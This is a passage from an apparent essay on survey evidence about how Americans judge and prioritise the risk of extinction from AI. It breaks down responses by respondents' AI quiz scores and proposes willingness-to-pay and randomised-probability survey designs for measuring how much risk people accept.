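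Bryson Gillette's survey allows a rough check of that second prediction. It asked whether each of six risks was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Overall, 66% said the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason, 65% said the same of power concentrating in whoever creates the technology, and 61% of changes to human society and values. One would expect extinction to stand out more. The pattern depended on how people scored on the survey's AI quiz.

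| Quiz score | Lowest share among the six risks | Highest share | Share for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Moderate | 61% | 66% | 65% |
| Low | 48% | 52% | 48% |

People with high scores distinguished extinction slightly from the other risks. Those with low scores made almost no distinction, and extinction tied for last place. We would expect this if many of them were giving a general opinion of AI instead of judging each risk. But a person can sincerely think that all six are good reasons, and no available answer was stronger than "very good reason". The question was also awkward because it asked whether something was a good or bad reason *not* to do something, so some of the 23% who called extinction a bad reason may have misread it.

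Finally, some people may give the issue low priority because they think the chance is tiny. Someone who puts extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million can sensibly rank it below the price of food. This may well account for many of the 73% who did not call extinction likely, but it can't account for the 25% who did and still put other issues first, unless they used "likely" very loosely. If people's estimates determined their priorities, AI's ranking should rise steadily with those estimates, but The Argument's figures show at most a small increase. A survey that asked the same people for a percentage, a date and a ranking of issues could compare this explanation with the others directly.

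I lean towards none of them alone.

 The evidence is strongest for nearer worries and a sense of powerlessness, which could easily work together, but no poll here separates them.

### Putting a price on the risk

These answers don't show how large a risk people would accept from AI, or how much they would give up to reduce it. Support for a policy means little until people know what it costs. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor-in-chief, made this point about another of the poll's findings, that voters would support a universal basic income if AI caused widespread harm. She asked whether they had $50,000 or $15,000 per person in mind.

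Asking people how much they would pay to remove the risk of extinction could reveal how likely they think it is. American transport officials have valued preventing one death at roughly $13 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. A 2% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly, is a yearly risk of about 1 in 3,700. At the officials' rate, removing that risk would be worth roughly $3,500 a year to each person, counting only that person's own death. Removing a 1 in 30 million chance over the same period would be worth less than a cent a year.

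If people said they would pay $100 a year, that would be far too little for someone who believed the higher estimate and thousands of times too much for someone who believed the lower one. Researchers could ask some people for a percentage and others for odds, then ask everyone what they would pay. If both groups named similar sums, the gap between their estimates would have little to do with how seriously they took the danger.

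Researchers could measure how much risk people accept by telling randomly chosen groups to assume different chances of extinction (1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million) and asking whether AI development should continue. Respondents would not have to come up with a probability themselves, and researchers could see how low the risk must be before more than half support continuing. If support were the same in every group, that would suggest people were reacting to the word "extinction" and ignoring the number, much as people who offered to pay to save birds from drowning ignored how many birds there were.

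People often promise more in a survey than they would pay, so a small real payment would be more convincing. Researchers could give each participant $10 to keep or divide among charities, including one that works on AI safety. Someone who calls extinction likely just to express annoyance with AI companies would have little reason to give up the money.
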